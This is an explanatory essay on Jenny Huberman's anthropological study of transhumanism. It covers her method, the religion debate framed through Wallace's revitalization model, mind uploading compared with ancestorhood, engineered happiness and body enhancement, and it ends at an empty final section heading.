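# Jenny Huberman's anthropology of transhumanism

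## Who is Jenny Huberman, and how did she study transhumanists?

Jenny Huberman is a cultural anthropologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. She is known for her work on transhumanism, the movement to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits. Cambridge University Press published her book *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars* in December 2020, with a 2021 copyright date. In it, Huberman (2020) compares American transhumanists with people of other times and places, including the Ojibwa of North America and hunter-gatherers. She wants to know what transhumanists believe and why it makes sense to them, and mostly leaves it to others to judge whether they are right.

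Huberman studied other topics in anthropology before turning to transhumanism. She received her doctorate from the University of Chicago in 2006, according to UMKC's profile page, *Jennifer Huberman*. Her first book, *Ambivalent Encounters* (2012), is an ethnography of Banaras, an Indian city where children earn money informally from Western tourists. She then wrote about death in the digital age, which led her to the transhumanists. A later book, *The Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, is about the ideology of the digital economy.

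### The ideas she set out to study

The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, as the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) recounts in *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry. The movement took shape in California in the 1980s. Its members hope for much longer lives, enhanced minds and bodies, and settlements in space, and many of them look forward to a "posthuman" future. Huberman takes her definition of "posthuman" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a being with at least one general capacity (health, thinking or emotion) that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. A person who stayed healthy for a thousand years would therefore be posthuman even with an ordinary intellect.

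The Singularity and superintelligence also come up constantly in this literature. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a coming period of very rapid technological change in which humans merge with machine intelligence. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the concept in 1993. Farman describes it as a horizon beyond which the laws and certainties people now rely on no longer apply, because machine intelligence is growing so fast. Many transhumanists expect this process to produce superintelligence, which is machine intelligence that greatly surpasses human intelligence in general.

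Mind uploading, or mind cloning, is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Supporters argue that everything, including the brain, consists of patterns of information or can at least be described by them. Since a computer can record and change information, they conclude that a mind should be able to move from the brain to another medium, and that the person would survive the body's death. Each step of this argument is open to dispute, especially the first.

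The movement is small. Huberman cites a 2005 count of about 3,000 members in the World Transhumanist Association, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 transhumanists worldwide. She thinks the movement deserves study anyway, because some of its adherents are rich and well placed in Silicon Valley, and because their ideas about the future have spread far beyond its members.

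### From hostility to comparison

Huberman writes in her *Introduction* (2020) that she discovered transhumanism by chance. She had begun to write about online mourning and memorials when she came across *Virtually Human*, a 2014 book in which the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues that software copies of people will be conscious and will deserve rights. Huberman found it "kind of horrifying". She wondered whether she wanted her great-great-grandmother's avatar at Thanksgiving dinner, or conscious robots looking after her grandparents. She would read a few pages, put the book down and say aloud that it was completely crazy.

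This embarrassed her professionally, since she spends every semester teaching students to understand people whose beliefs look strange, but it also attracted her. Reading further, she found that most scholars who wrote on transhumanism had reacted as she had and then based their arguments on that reaction. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world. The philosopher Gary Elkins argued that transhumanists misunderstand human nature because they wrongly assume that humans can be reduced to information.

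Huberman's alternative is cultural relativism, the anthropological practice of explaining a belief from within the way of life it belongs to, without first measuring it against one's own. She remarks that anthropologists would think it very odd if a colleague set out to prove that the Nuer of East Africa are wrong about human nature, and asks why scholars do this with transhumanists. Elkins argues that a person is more than information, but Huberman sides with anthropologists who ask what would lead somebody to think a person is only information, and what role neurobiology and computer science play in that belief.

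The parallel with the Nuer is imperfect because transhumanists make predictions about medicine and machines, which may turn out false. Explaining why Rothblatt expects an uploaded mind to be the same person does little to show whether it would be. Some transhumanists also have the means to act on their beliefs in ways that affect everyone else. Huberman sees this second difficulty, and suspects that these people's power is part of why scholars lose their composure. She argues on practical grounds that a debate about the future should start with understanding, since the ethnographic record holds too many interventions that went wrong because people criticised before they tried to analyse.

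By the end of the book, Huberman does pass judgment, arguing that transhumanists overlook how enhancements offered as free choices could become standards that everybody has to meet. Other anthropologists are blunter. Farman, who has done long fieldwork among people seeking immortality through technology, concludes that transhumanist forms of life are a danger, especially to those whose position in society is already precarious. Anthropological training evidently does not require neutrality, and Huberman's restraint is best read as a rule to postpone judgment.

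### A book with two aims

Huberman's hostility turned into a project when she noticed that transhumanists want to change the person, the body, the family, the cosmos and the social order, which were also the headings of her own introductory course. Her book therefore analyses transhumanism as a social movement and uses the movement to teach cultural anthropology to beginners. Each of the seven chapters pairs a transhumanist hope with a classic topic in anthropology.

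| Chapter | Transhumanist hope | Classic topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remade species and society | Revitalization movements, Anthony Wallace's term for organized efforts to build a more satisfying culture |
| 2 | Immortality as an avatar | The making of ancestors |
| 3 | Lasting bliss through drugs and genetic engineering | Ideas of happiness and the good life |
| 4 | The right to alter one's own body | The body as a "social skin", from work on the Kayapo of Brazil |
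| 5 | Minds and persons that are not human | The self among the Ojibwa, as Irving Hallowell described it |
| 6 | Digital children, robot kin, designer babies | Kinship |
| 7 | An economy without scarcity | Marshall Sahlins's account of hunter-gatherers as affluent because they want little |

Huberman calls this her "back to the future" approach and admits that it is "woefully unfashionable". She agrees that newer schools, such as cyborg anthropology and the study of humans together with other species, have merits, but she preferred the older authors, partly out of loyalty. She complains that academics treat the new as the good, and that students no longer recognise the names of people their teachers had to read. She also finds the older comparisons useful, because a contrast with another society shows what is peculiar to transhumanists and reminds readers that the transhumanist vision is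 only one of many possible ones. Similarities matter to her as much, such as the fact that people who want avatars and people who honour ancestors are both dealing with death.

The essay *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* in Public Books summarizes Huberman's premise that concepts anthropologists developed for small, non-Western societies may also fit communities that so far exist only in transhumanists' imagination. Her chapters follow the units of a course, so the topics transhumanists argue about most do not always get proportionate space. For example, Huberman discusses superintelligence within the chapter on the self instead of giving it its own chapter.

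Jon Bialecki (2024), who has studied Mormon transhumanists, calls the book a solid teaching text in *Huberman, Jennifer. Transhumanism*, a review for the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*. He also welcomes it as a corrective for readers tempted to accept the movement's view of itself as an escape from humanity, when it is arguably one more example of humanity. This praise comes from a passage the publisher chose for the book's Cambridge page, which is unlikely to include criticism. The theologian Oliver Dürr (2022) also reviewed the book, in *Jenny Huberman. Transhumanism. From Ancestors to Avatars*, and a Polish translation by Tomasz Sieczkowski, *Transhumanizm* (2023), appeared in Łódź.

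### How she gathered her evidence

Since Bronisław Malinowski's work in the early twentieth century, anthropologists have expected one another to do fieldwork, which means living among a group for a long time, watching daily life and listening to what people say about it. Huberman instead studied transhumanists through their books, manifestos, blogs, discussion forums and recorded talks, and through interviews that other people had published. She also went to conventions and gatherings, and followed up with long conversations over Skype. James Hughes, a sociologist and former president of the World Transhumanist Association, answered her questions by email.

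Huberman did her largest piece of first-hand research with Michelle Smirnova, a colleague at UMKC. They wrote a grant application that paid for them to attend BDYHAX, a convention in Austin, Texas, in 2018 and 2019. They interviewed more than forty people from the overlapping circles of do-it-yourself transhumanists, body hackers and biohackers. Some people in this scene, who call themselves "grinders", put chips and magnets under their own skin to gain new senses. They tend to want technology to be open to all, and they dislike the idea of selling enhancement for profit.

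Huberman gives several reasons for working this way. Transhumanists don't live together in one place. They meet at conferences and through companies, foundations and journals, and much of the American movement grew up online. Its most famous figures are hard to reach, but they publish and speak often, so it is much easier to study what they say than to observe how they live. She also wanted to cover the whole range of transhumanist plans in one book, and immersion in a single group would have given her depth on only one of them.

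Her last reason is that many scientists work on things transhumanists want without calling themselves transhumanists, and transhumanists like to claim them. Huberman therefore concentrates on people who use the name for themselves, though she concedes that the boundary sometimes blurs. It is already unclear in her introduction, which lists Jeff Bezos among those who turned transhumanist visions into profitable businesses without indicating that he has ever called himself a transhumanist.

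### Is it still ethnography?

Huberman herself cites Farman's 2019 criticism that few scholars and journalists writing on transhumanism had spent much time with transhumanist groups. She grants that her book is not a traditional ethnography and that it may put her closer to Edward Tylor and James Frazer, the Victorian scholars who compared cultures from their libraries, than to Malinowski. But she denies that this makes it any less anthropological. If a method defined the discipline, she argues, the many sociologists, political scientists and journalists who now do fieldwork would have to call themselves anthropologists. In her view, a kind of question defines anthropology, one that draws on the comparative study of humankind and adds to it.

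This reply shows only that fieldwork is not sufficient to make someone an anthropologist, while her critics hold that it is necessary. Comparison isn't unique to anthropology either, and Huberman herself quotes a sociologist, C. Wright Mills, on its usefulness. A better defence is that no one can do fieldwork in a posthuman society, because there isn't one. Public Books makes the general point that participant observation ties a researcher to the present, which is awkward for studying the future. If the object of study is a vision, the texts in which people set it out are good evidence of it.

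The people who hold this vision live in the present, however, and Huberman's reliance on prominent spokesmen limits what she can show about them. The spokesmen write to persuade. Huberman cites the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, who argues that Kurzweil and other authors use popular science books to win public attention and research money. She also notes that some well-known transhumanists do no research and mainly speak for the cause. Her chapter on happiness relies heavily on one philosopher, David Pearce, and the manifesto he put online in 1995. The chapter explains fully what Pearce wants, but it is harder to tell how many others want the same. Huberman mentions in a note that Rothblatt, for one, rejects the strong role Pearce gives to biology.

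The interviews only partly make up for this, because they are with hobbyists. Huberman studies the most influential American transhumanists, whom she describes as mostly white, male, highly educated and libertarian, largely through what they have chosen to publish. So she has the most direct evidence about the people least able to bring about a posthuman future.

Anya Bernstein's long fieldwork with Russian transhumanists suggests what Huberman may have missed. In Farman's summary, Bernstein found that they disagreed about how mind relates to body and what a person is. They also cared more about kin and the collective than the Americans did. Researchers who spend a long time with a group can learn of such disputes, which its spokesmen have little reason to publicize. Huberman acknowledges that fieldwork will yield insights her study cannot. Her study offers breadth instead, and her account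 of what leading transhumanists *say* they want is well supported by her sources. Those sources give weaker support to her claims about motives, such as her suggestion that transhumanists swing between visions of paradise and catastrophe to ward off anxiety about an uncertain future. She presents this as a suspicion, and published manifestos could hardly support more.

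## Does Huberman think transhumanism is a religion?

Huberman doesn't decide whether transhumanism is a religion. In *Is Transhumanism a Revitalization Movement?* (2020), the first chapter of her book, she instead asks whether it fits the anthropologist Anthony Wallace's 1956 model of revitalization movements, which are deliberate efforts to build a more satisfying culture. She finds that it partly does, and thinks it may be too early to say more.

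Huberman writes of "prophets" and converts and says that transhumanists deify intelligence, so readers can easily think she calls the movement a religion. Much of this vocabulary comes from Wallace, who applied his model to the French Revolution as well as to religious movements such as early Buddhism and the nineteenth-century Native American Ghost Dance.

### The debate she wanted to recast

Robert Geraci argues that transhumanism is a religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books on robotics and artificial intelligence, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. These writers feel alienated because people learn slowly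 and die early. Their new world is cyberspace, where uploaded minds will need only virtual bodies, and they expect machines to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them closely enough. They believe evolution guarantees this future, as the ancient writers believed God guaranteed theirs.

Geraci concludes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that transhumanism is a religious movement. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that it also covers much philosophy and science fiction. Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and popular books on Japanese robotics do not share the Western authors' apocalyptic hopes. If people with similar machines but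 different religious traditions hope for different things, their traditions probably influence what they hope for. Geraci admits that research on Japan is still tentative and at an early stage.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) argues in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on how one defines religion. She considers transhumanists who want to enhance human beings now straightforwardly secular, but says those who look forward to immortality in computers have an eschatology, a doctrine of last things. This second group seeks what religions have long promised, but through technology instead of prayer, ritual and moral discipline. She calls the result a hybrid of the religious and the secular. She also claims that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", which is hard to reconcile with her remark that it will eventually develop its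 own rituals.

Most transhumanists insist that they are secular, and Abou Farman argues that this insistence is central to their identity. In Huberman's summary of Farman's account, modern science emptied the universe of purpose, and transhumanists now use science to put purpose back. Farman finds an early version of this idea in Julian Huxley's 1957 essay. Huxley opens it by describing the universe as becoming conscious of itself, and he gives humans the job of helping the universe realize its potential. Tirosh-Samuelson reads Huxley as a religious thinker and points out that he had published a book called *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier.

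The two scholars describe much the same hope but disagree about what to call it. Tirosh-Samuelson even agrees with Farman that transhumanists "re-enchant" the secular. Neither label fits every transhumanist, since the Mormon Transhumanist Association has members who already belong to a church. Since Huberman wrote, Michael Sherbert (2024) has argued in a dissertation that transhumanism is a survival of Christian ideology in secular and scientific form. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) discusses religious language among people on all sides of the race to build AI.

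### How Wallace thought movements begin

Wallace's model starts from the mazeway, his term for the picture of self, society and world that a person uses to cope with life. He argued that society stays fairly steady as long as people share a mazeway that works. War, economic change or foreign domination can upset this stability. Some people then cling to old habits that no longer help them, others try new ones, and the difference between the two groups adds to the strain. Wallace called this period "cultural distortion" and thought that revitalization movements were likely to appear when it was at its worst.

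Such movements may try to revive a lost way of life, import a foreign one, or create a new one. Transhumanists belong to the last group. Wallace also described six phases that a successful movement passes through, and Huberman discusses them in order.

### The six phases

In the first phase, mazeway reformulation, a person, often after loss or hardship, has a vision or sudden insight and proposes a new way to live. Huberman's main example is Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California for a doctorate. In 1992, he and the lawyer Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, named after a word invented as the opposite of entropy. Its principles included "perpetual progress" and "boundless expansion". Both men had renamed themselves. More, born Max O'Connor, wanted a constant reminder to keep improving, and Morrow, born Tom Bell, wanted to change how people thought of him. Wallace's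 visionaries typically undergo a change of personality. Huberman presents the new names as an outward sign of such a change, but admits that she can't tell how far either man changed inwardly.

The rest of this phase fits transhumanism badly because Wallace expected one visionary, and American transhumanists had several. In the 1970s, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, urged people to direct their own evolution and overcome death. Moravec's writing on mind uploading became essential reading in the 1980s, and Kurzweil later attracted devoted followers among singularitarians. Since many of these men drew on the same science fiction, Huberman attributes their visions to collective creativity more than to private inspiration.

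Most of the American founders were also well off, whereas scholars usually trace religious movements to deprived people. Huberman responds with the anthropologist David Aberle's argument that deprivation is relative, a gap between what people legitimately expect and what they have. The early transhumanists expected boundless progress, so ordinary human life disappointed them. This definition makes the model fit the founders, but it is too broad. Almost everyone has less than they would like, and if a successful lawyer counts as deprived because he will die, deprivation no longer helps predict who will start a movement. Huberman also doesn't explain why the expectation of endless life was legitimate.

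The second phase is communication, in which the prophet and his disciples spread the message. More and Morrow spread theirs through conferences, an email list and a magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls himself a crusader and says he wants to "evangelize" for longer lives. Huberman also points to the many manifestos transhumanists write, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* and an anarchist one that its supporters drafted together online. These examples are good evidence of zeal, but they don't show that the zeal is religious, since political radicals also write manifestos and software companies employ "evangelists".

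The third stage is organization. In 1998, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association as an umbrella for several groups. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its founding list of questions and answers, and it soon had an annual conference and a journal. Bostrom wanted transhumanism to be more academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. James Hughes became secretary in 2001, and the association adopted a constitution and registered as a non-profit. This fits Wallace's observation that political leaders tend to take over from religious ones at this stage. Huberman is less clear about how the association began. She writes in one place that the Extropy Institute developed into it, and in another that Bostrom and Pearce established it to bring the extropians and other groups together.

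Huberman has most to say about the fourth phase, adaptation, in which a movement changes its message to meet resistance. She describes four changes in the 2000s:

- Transhumanists became less optimistic and wrote more about existential risks, the dangers that could end civilization or the human species.
- They cultivated a more scholarly image. Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004, and the *Journal of Transhumanism* became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
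- They grew friendlier towards religion. Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, wrote in 2007 about what religious and transhumanist views have in common.
- Hughes and Bostrom promoted a "democratic transhumanism" that would regulate new technologies and share their benefits, against the libertarians who had dominated the early movement.

Huberman illustrates the first change with two versions of the Transhumanist Declaration. The 1998 text said it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" prevented the benefits of technology. The 2009 text admits that humanity faces serious risks, adds that "not all change is progress", and calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. She links the change to a darker national mood after the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and other shocks, but at least some of the new caution came from inside the movement. The 1998 text already warned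 that a disaster or war involving advanced technologies might wipe out intelligent life, and her own first example of the change is an essay on human extinction that Bostrom published in 2001.

She also overstates how complete the political change was. In her main text, she describes the movement as going from a narrow elite to a more varied membership within a decade, but she concedes in a note that American transhumanism is still largely white, male and elite.

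In the fifth phase, cultural transformation, most of the population accepts the new way of life. Transhumanism, with perhaps ten thousand adherents, is far from this. As evidence of its wider influence, Huberman cites Tirosh-Samuelson, who sees transhumanist themes throughout culture and politics. Geraci gives more concrete examples. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate program at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. These cases show that people with money and power listened to transhumanists, but Wallace's fifth phase requires a whole society to change its mazeway.

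The sixth phase is routinization, when the new culture becomes the normal one. Huberman says transhumanism hasn't reached it, because many Americans, religious and secular, reject the movement's aims. But she thinks transhumanist projects are already changing ideas of what a normal body or mind is.

### Evangelicals, transhumanists and the bomb

Wallace's theory requires a society under stress, but transhumanists first organized in southern California during a technology boom. Huberman attributes the stress to the Cold War. She argues that fear of communism and nuclear war distorted American culture from the 1940s to the 1980s and produced two opposite responses.

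One came from evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. They gave up their nineteenth-century predecessors' hopes for social progress and trusted in faith and the return of Christ. The preacher Billy Graham said in 1949 that God had left people a choice between revival and judgment. The early transhumanists saw a choice between entropy and extropy, and answered such visions of doom with what Huberman calls "almost maniacal optimism". She describes the relationship as "symmetrical schismogenesis", the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for a conflict that grows as each side reacts to the other's reactions. She sees the same process between the United States and the Soviet Union.

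Huberman shows a parallel here, but not a cause. The historian Angela Lahr, whom she cites, documents how the Cold War made mainstream politics more receptive to evangelical ideas. Huberman offers no comparable evidence for the transhumanists, and quotes no founder who says that fear of nuclear war motivated him. When she quotes More on his early motives, he recalls an interest in the occult at about the age of ten and a wish for powers beyond normal human ones. The Extropy Institute opened in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, so its optimism might have come as much from the end of the Cold War as from the earlier dread.

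Bateson's process also needs two sides that respond to each other, but Graham spoke decades before the movement existed. The evangelical author Stephen Quayle attacked transhumanists directly, warning of monstrous hybrids of humans, animals and machines, but in 2003, long after the Cold War ended. Huberman has better evidence of recent hostility. Hughes expects violent clashes with religious conservatives, and Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate in 2016, predicts a heated national conflict. But these are forecasts by one side, and they don't show how the movement began.

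Farman describes a more direct link to the Cold War. FM-2030 turned to his "cosmic" politics after losing faith in Cold War politics and nationalism, though this disillusionment is different from dread of the bomb. Farman also traces the movement to people with other motives, such as Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher behind cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later). Ettinger began to think about death and science in hospital, while recovering from wounds he received in the Second World War.

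Evangelicals and transhumanists were less opposed than Huberman's main argument suggests. She says in a note that both were anti-communist, favored free markets, and offered salvation to individuals, the evangelicals for their souls and the transhumanists for their bodies. Tirosh-Samuelson goes further and calls evangelical discourse "technologically optimistic", while Huberman calls the evangelical path "anti-science and technology". Neither description suits all evangelicals. Hal Lindsey, a best-selling author whom both scholars mention, promised that believers would rise to meet Christ "without benefit of science", which sounds closer to Huberman's view.

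### Objections to Wallace

Anthropologists have criticized Wallace's model on several grounds. He compared society to an organism that stress knocks off balance, but societies are not organic wholes and are rarely in a steady state. Many movements develop without the deliberate planning he described, and their phases can come in a different order from his. Some critics find the model too optimistic because he paid little attention to the divisions that such movements cause. Others distrust his use of individual psychology to explain what whole societies do.

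Huberman grants that these criticisms have merit, but she replies that an outdated and partly defective model can still be "good to think with" because it prompts comparison. Her own chapter supports this to some extent, since the number of visionaries and the wealth of the founders seem odd only because Wallace led her to expect something else.

The model is much less useful as an explanation. Transhumanism fits it best in communication, organization and adaptation, but political parties and charities do all of these things too. It fits loosely or not at all with Wallace's more distinctive claims, which concern social stress, a single visionary and a new culture that most people come to accept. The two unfinished phases don't refute Wallace, since he thought many movements stall or are suppressed early on, but allowing for this also makes his model harder to test.

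Even if transhumanism fit the model of a revitalization movement better, that would not settle whether it is a religion, because such movements can be religious, like the Ghost Dance, or mainly secular, like the French Revolution. In a note, Huberman quotes Wallace's way of telling the two apart, but she does not apply it. Wallace defined secular action as the manipulation of relationships among humans, and religious action as the manipulation of relationships between humans and supernatural beings. He thought that every revitalization movement involves some secular action, and that movements differ in how much religious action they add. By that standard, most American transhumanists are hardly religious, unless the godlike machines that some of them expect count as supernatural beings.

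## What does Huberman make of mind uploading, and where does capitalism come in?

Many transhumanists want the life after death that religions have long promised. In *Ancestors and Avatars*, the second chapter of her book, Huberman (2020) compares their hope of uploading their minds with the much older practice of turning the dead into ancestors. Her 2018 article had also dealt with mind cloning. She thinks uploading may be a long way off or even fanciful, but she is more interested in why people want it. She argues that it appeals to transhumanists because it suits the values of the capitalist society they live in. Later chapters extend this argument to their ideas about happiness, the body and wealth.

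### From mindfile to mindclone

Huberman takes much of her account of uploading from Martine Rothblatt's *Virtually Human*. Rothblatt describes a mindfile, a digital record of a person's thoughts, feelings, ideas and experiences. Mindware, a kind of operating system, processes this record to identify how the person usually behaves and predict how they would respond to something new. Rothblatt expects the combination of mindfile and mindware to produce a mindclone, a conscious software copy of the person.

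Rothblatt holds that a mindclone and its original are the same person, "dispersed across two platforms", so the person would survive when the body died. The mindclone could then live as a virtual figure in cyberspace, in a robot, or in a body of flesh. She predicts that medicine will be able to grow an adult-sized body outside the womb in as little as twenty months and write the mind into its brain. Mindclones could also have children, which she calls bemans. Two mindclones would combine elements of their personalities with the help of "software fertility doctors". The resulting beman would be conscious, as unique as any human child, and would take years to grow up.

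Rothblatt and her wife, Bina, founded Terasem, a movement whose four principles include "Death is Optional" and "God is Technological". Its foundation is responsible for LifeNaut and for BINA48, a machine replica of Bina Rothblatt. LifeNaut encourages people to build a digital archive of their memories and personal information, according to the University of Bergen's *Technoscientific Immortality*, which outlines planned fieldwork with the movement. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that from 2010 users could also pay $99 to send in cheek cells, which the foundation keeps in liquid nitrogen. One Terasem participant describes the movement as "small but growing" on their website, Turing Church.

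Rothblatt's plan still lacks mindware. Software can already imitate a dead person in conversation, using the data they left behind, but the plan needs software that is conscious. In 2025, Terasem Movement Transreligion's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* published Ruben Novoa's article "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?", whose title suggests that the work is unfinished.

### Ancestors and avatars

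The psychologists Robert Jay Lifton and Eric Olson wrote of "symbolic immortality", the sense that something of oneself will continue after death, for example through children, lasting works or religion. Rothblatt says that mindclones will offer actual immortality. Huberman first asks how these two ways of surviving death differ, and addresses Rothblatt's claim at the end of her chapter.

| | Ancestors | Avatars |
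|---|---|---|
| Main value | Kinship | Individual autonomy |
| Who is responsible | Surviving relatives, as a ritual duty | The individual, as a personal choice |
| The past | A resource for making the future | A burden to leave behind |
| Separation at death | The dead must leave, and the living must accept it | Nobody has to leave |
| Setting | Places, such as burial grounds and shrines | Spaces, such as cyberspace or outer space |

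The Tallensi of northern Ghana, whom the anthropologist Meyer Fortes studied, illustrate the left-hand column. To become an ancestor, a Tallensi man needs living descendants of the right kind, which having a son secures. Doing good or leaving fond memories does not make him one. Fortes added that the ancestor's authority survives, rather than his ghost, and that his descendants go on organizing their relations with one another around that authority.

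Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, says he feels as protective of his future uploaded self as of his future physical self, and he will fight for his right to live on in a robotic body. Unlike a Tallensi ancestor, he would need no descendants, but he would presumably count the plan as a failure if only his authority survived. The New Statesman (2025) describes Silicon Valley's immortalists in the same way: "They do not want to be remembered; they want to be remembering." Tallensi ancestorhood would not satisfy them. Huberman says some societies expect the dead person's own personality or spirit to survive, and her comparison works better for those.

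The most revealing contrast is in how the dead separate from the living. The Chuuk of Micronesia say that spirits must learn how to be dead, and in many societies the rites give mourners time to accept their loss. Rothblatt, however, expects to keep sharing holidays and family news after her body is gone. Huberman thinks this would change how people grieve, though she finds it hard to say how. Death also passes authority to the next generation. In some societies, a son cannot sacrifice to his ancestors until his own father has died. Parents who stayed on as avatars might never pass that authority to their children.

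Huberman also finds similarities. Science fiction supports belief in uploading much as myths support belief in ancestors. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, for example, traces his interest to Arthur C. Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*, in which a central computer stores citizens' minds between lives. Koene founded the organization Carboncopies to pursue minds that can run on something other than a brain.

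The contrast between duty and choice is weaker than the table suggests, because a person could choose to become an avatar but would depend on the living to remain one, much as an ancestor does. Other people would need to supply power, repair machines and pay for storage, possibly for centuries, but Terasem lists one of its three organizations as dissolved.

### A pattern of information or a soul?

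Huberman ends the chapter by arguing that seeing a person as a "pattern of information" takes as much symbolic imagination as seeing a person as a soul. She concludes that mind cloning, despite Rothblatt's claims about "actual" immortality, is another case of people using symbols to overcome a problem they cannot otherwise solve.

Her point about the soul is persuasive, because neuroscience and computing can describe what brains do, but no experiment shows that such a description is the person. Transhumanists choose to treat memory and personality as essential and the body as replaceable. The New Statesman traces this choice to John Locke, who tied the self to consciousness in 1690, and says the immortalists treat the question of what makes a self as settled.

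Huberman's comparison helps explain why uploading appeals to people, but it doesn't show that uploading cannot work. An idea can be symbolic and still guide a successful technology. Biologists describe DNA as a code, which is a metaphor, and they can edit it. Whether a machine could reproduce the workings of a particular brain is a question for neuroscience and engineering, and Tallensi beliefs about ancestors have no bearing on it.

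Huberman's argument has more bearing on whether a copy would be the same person. Suppose a mindclone runs perfectly while its original is still alive. Rothblatt counts them as one person, but unless they share every experience, they will soon differ. If the original then dies, it is hard to say that nobody has died. Hans Moravec looks forward to running several thinking, feeling versions of oneself. People could agree about everything these copies do and still disagree about who they are. They would have to rely on an idea of what a person is, and Huberman is right that such ideas vary from one society to another.

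She also treats "mind cloning" and "whole brain emulation" as names for the same technology. Rothblatt's mindclone would be built from a mindfile, the records of a person's life, whereas emulation would copy the workings of the brain. A mindfile leaves out whatever its owner never recorded, an objection that might not apply to a complete brain scan.

### Digital relatives

In her sixth chapter, Huberman asks what mindclones would do to the family. She starts with the anthropologist David Schneider, who argued in 1968 that Americans recognize relatives by blood and by marriage, and think kinship is about love. Rothblatt replaces blood with information. Her "bemes" are units of personality, such as a mannerism, a memory or a belief, and she declares that "the beme is mightier than the gene". A person's parents would also be the mindclone's parents.

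Much of the older pattern would survive. Relatives would still share a substance, though a digital one, and love would still hold them together. A widow could stay married to her husband's mindclone. The law would still create family ties, because Rothblatt wants mindclones and bemans to have the same marital and family rights as other people. She argues that dignity means respecting what a person values, and that at least some mindclones and bemans will value these rights.

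Huberman points out that Rothblatt doesn't explain who would raise beman babies, or why bemans should start as babies. Rothblatt expects citizenship to go only to beings with humanlike consciousness, so a conscious program with a very different mind would apparently not get it. Rothblatt's views may not be typical, since Huberman says that the family rarely interests transhumanists, most of whom are unmarried men.

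### Investors and personal data

Much of the money for immortality research comes from rich investors. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel has funded Aubrey de Grey's work on extending human life, and the Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov gave Koene the money to start Carboncopies. Huberman also quotes Rothblatt, who is enthusiastic about a market in personal data. Rothblatt predicts that companies will gather the information people have left around the internet, organize it and sell it back to them for their mindfiles.

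Huberman's larger claim is that avatars attract transhumanists by affirming individual autonomy and constant innovation, values she considers typical of late capitalist society. She makes this case most fully in her third chapter, on David Pearce.

### Engineered happiness

Pearce wants to use drugs, genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He thinks pain evolved because it helped genes spread, and that a better system of motivation could replace it. People would still feel better at some times than others, so they could notice mistakes and want to improve things, but even their low moods would be free of misery.

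Huberman contrasts this with societies that find value in suffering. People on the Micronesian island of Yap believe that suffering helps to orient individuals, families and communities towards future possibilities and past sacrifices, while happiness takes attention away from others. She concludes from such cases that abolishing suffering would make social, moral and religious life poorer. Pearce has an answer in a passage she quotes, which says that people have long struggled to rationalize anguish and draw some value from it. The Yapese may value suffering because it is good for them or because they cannot avoid it, and ethnography alone doesn't show which.

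Huberman explains Pearce's vision with "flexible accumulation", the geographer David Harvey's term for the form of capitalism, dating from the 1970s, in which standardized mass production gave way to quickly changing products, markets and working arrangements. In her summary, it rewards efficiency, productivity, customization and constant innovation, and it favors individual solutions to social problems. Pearce's future has all of these. He prefers customized drugs to months of talk therapy and promises that blissful people will have more willpower to pursue their goals. Huberman suggests that the personality he describes might suit the present economy better than the distant future.

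The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the economy produced Pearce's ideas. Huberman notes his debt to utilitarianism, whose founders wanted to maximize pleasure two centuries before flexible accumulation. She also likens his ideal to that of the Plains Indians, who in Ruth Benedict's account prized self-reliance and ecstatic experience while living by hunting and warfare. If they held these values without capitalism, Pearce might have too. Her explanation better fits his interest in productivity and customization.

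### The enhanced body as a new norm

Chapter 4 is about "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg argues that wide acceptance of this right would make it harder to force enhancement on anyone. Huberman replies that the right would not stop a society from changing its idea of a normal body. She calls the new standard "technonormativity" and expects it to create new inequalities.

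Huberman's evidence comes from the 2018 BDYHAX convention. The welcome bag held a sample of Qualia, a brain supplement, with a $30 coupon and the heading "BECOME REMARKABLE". She reads the advertisement as a neoliberal message that society will improve if individuals fix their brains. The keynote speaker, Justin Sanchez from DARPA, the American military's research agency, showed a film of an amputee soldier feeling his girlfriend's hand through a prosthetic. He then argued for bringing such technology into civilian life.

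In these examples people promote enhancement, but no one is shown suffering for going without it, so technonormativity remains a prediction. At least some people in the movement had evidently considered the danger, since the organizers also screened *Fixed*, a documentary told mainly by disabled people that warns of discrimination against unenhanced bodies.

### Two roads to plenty

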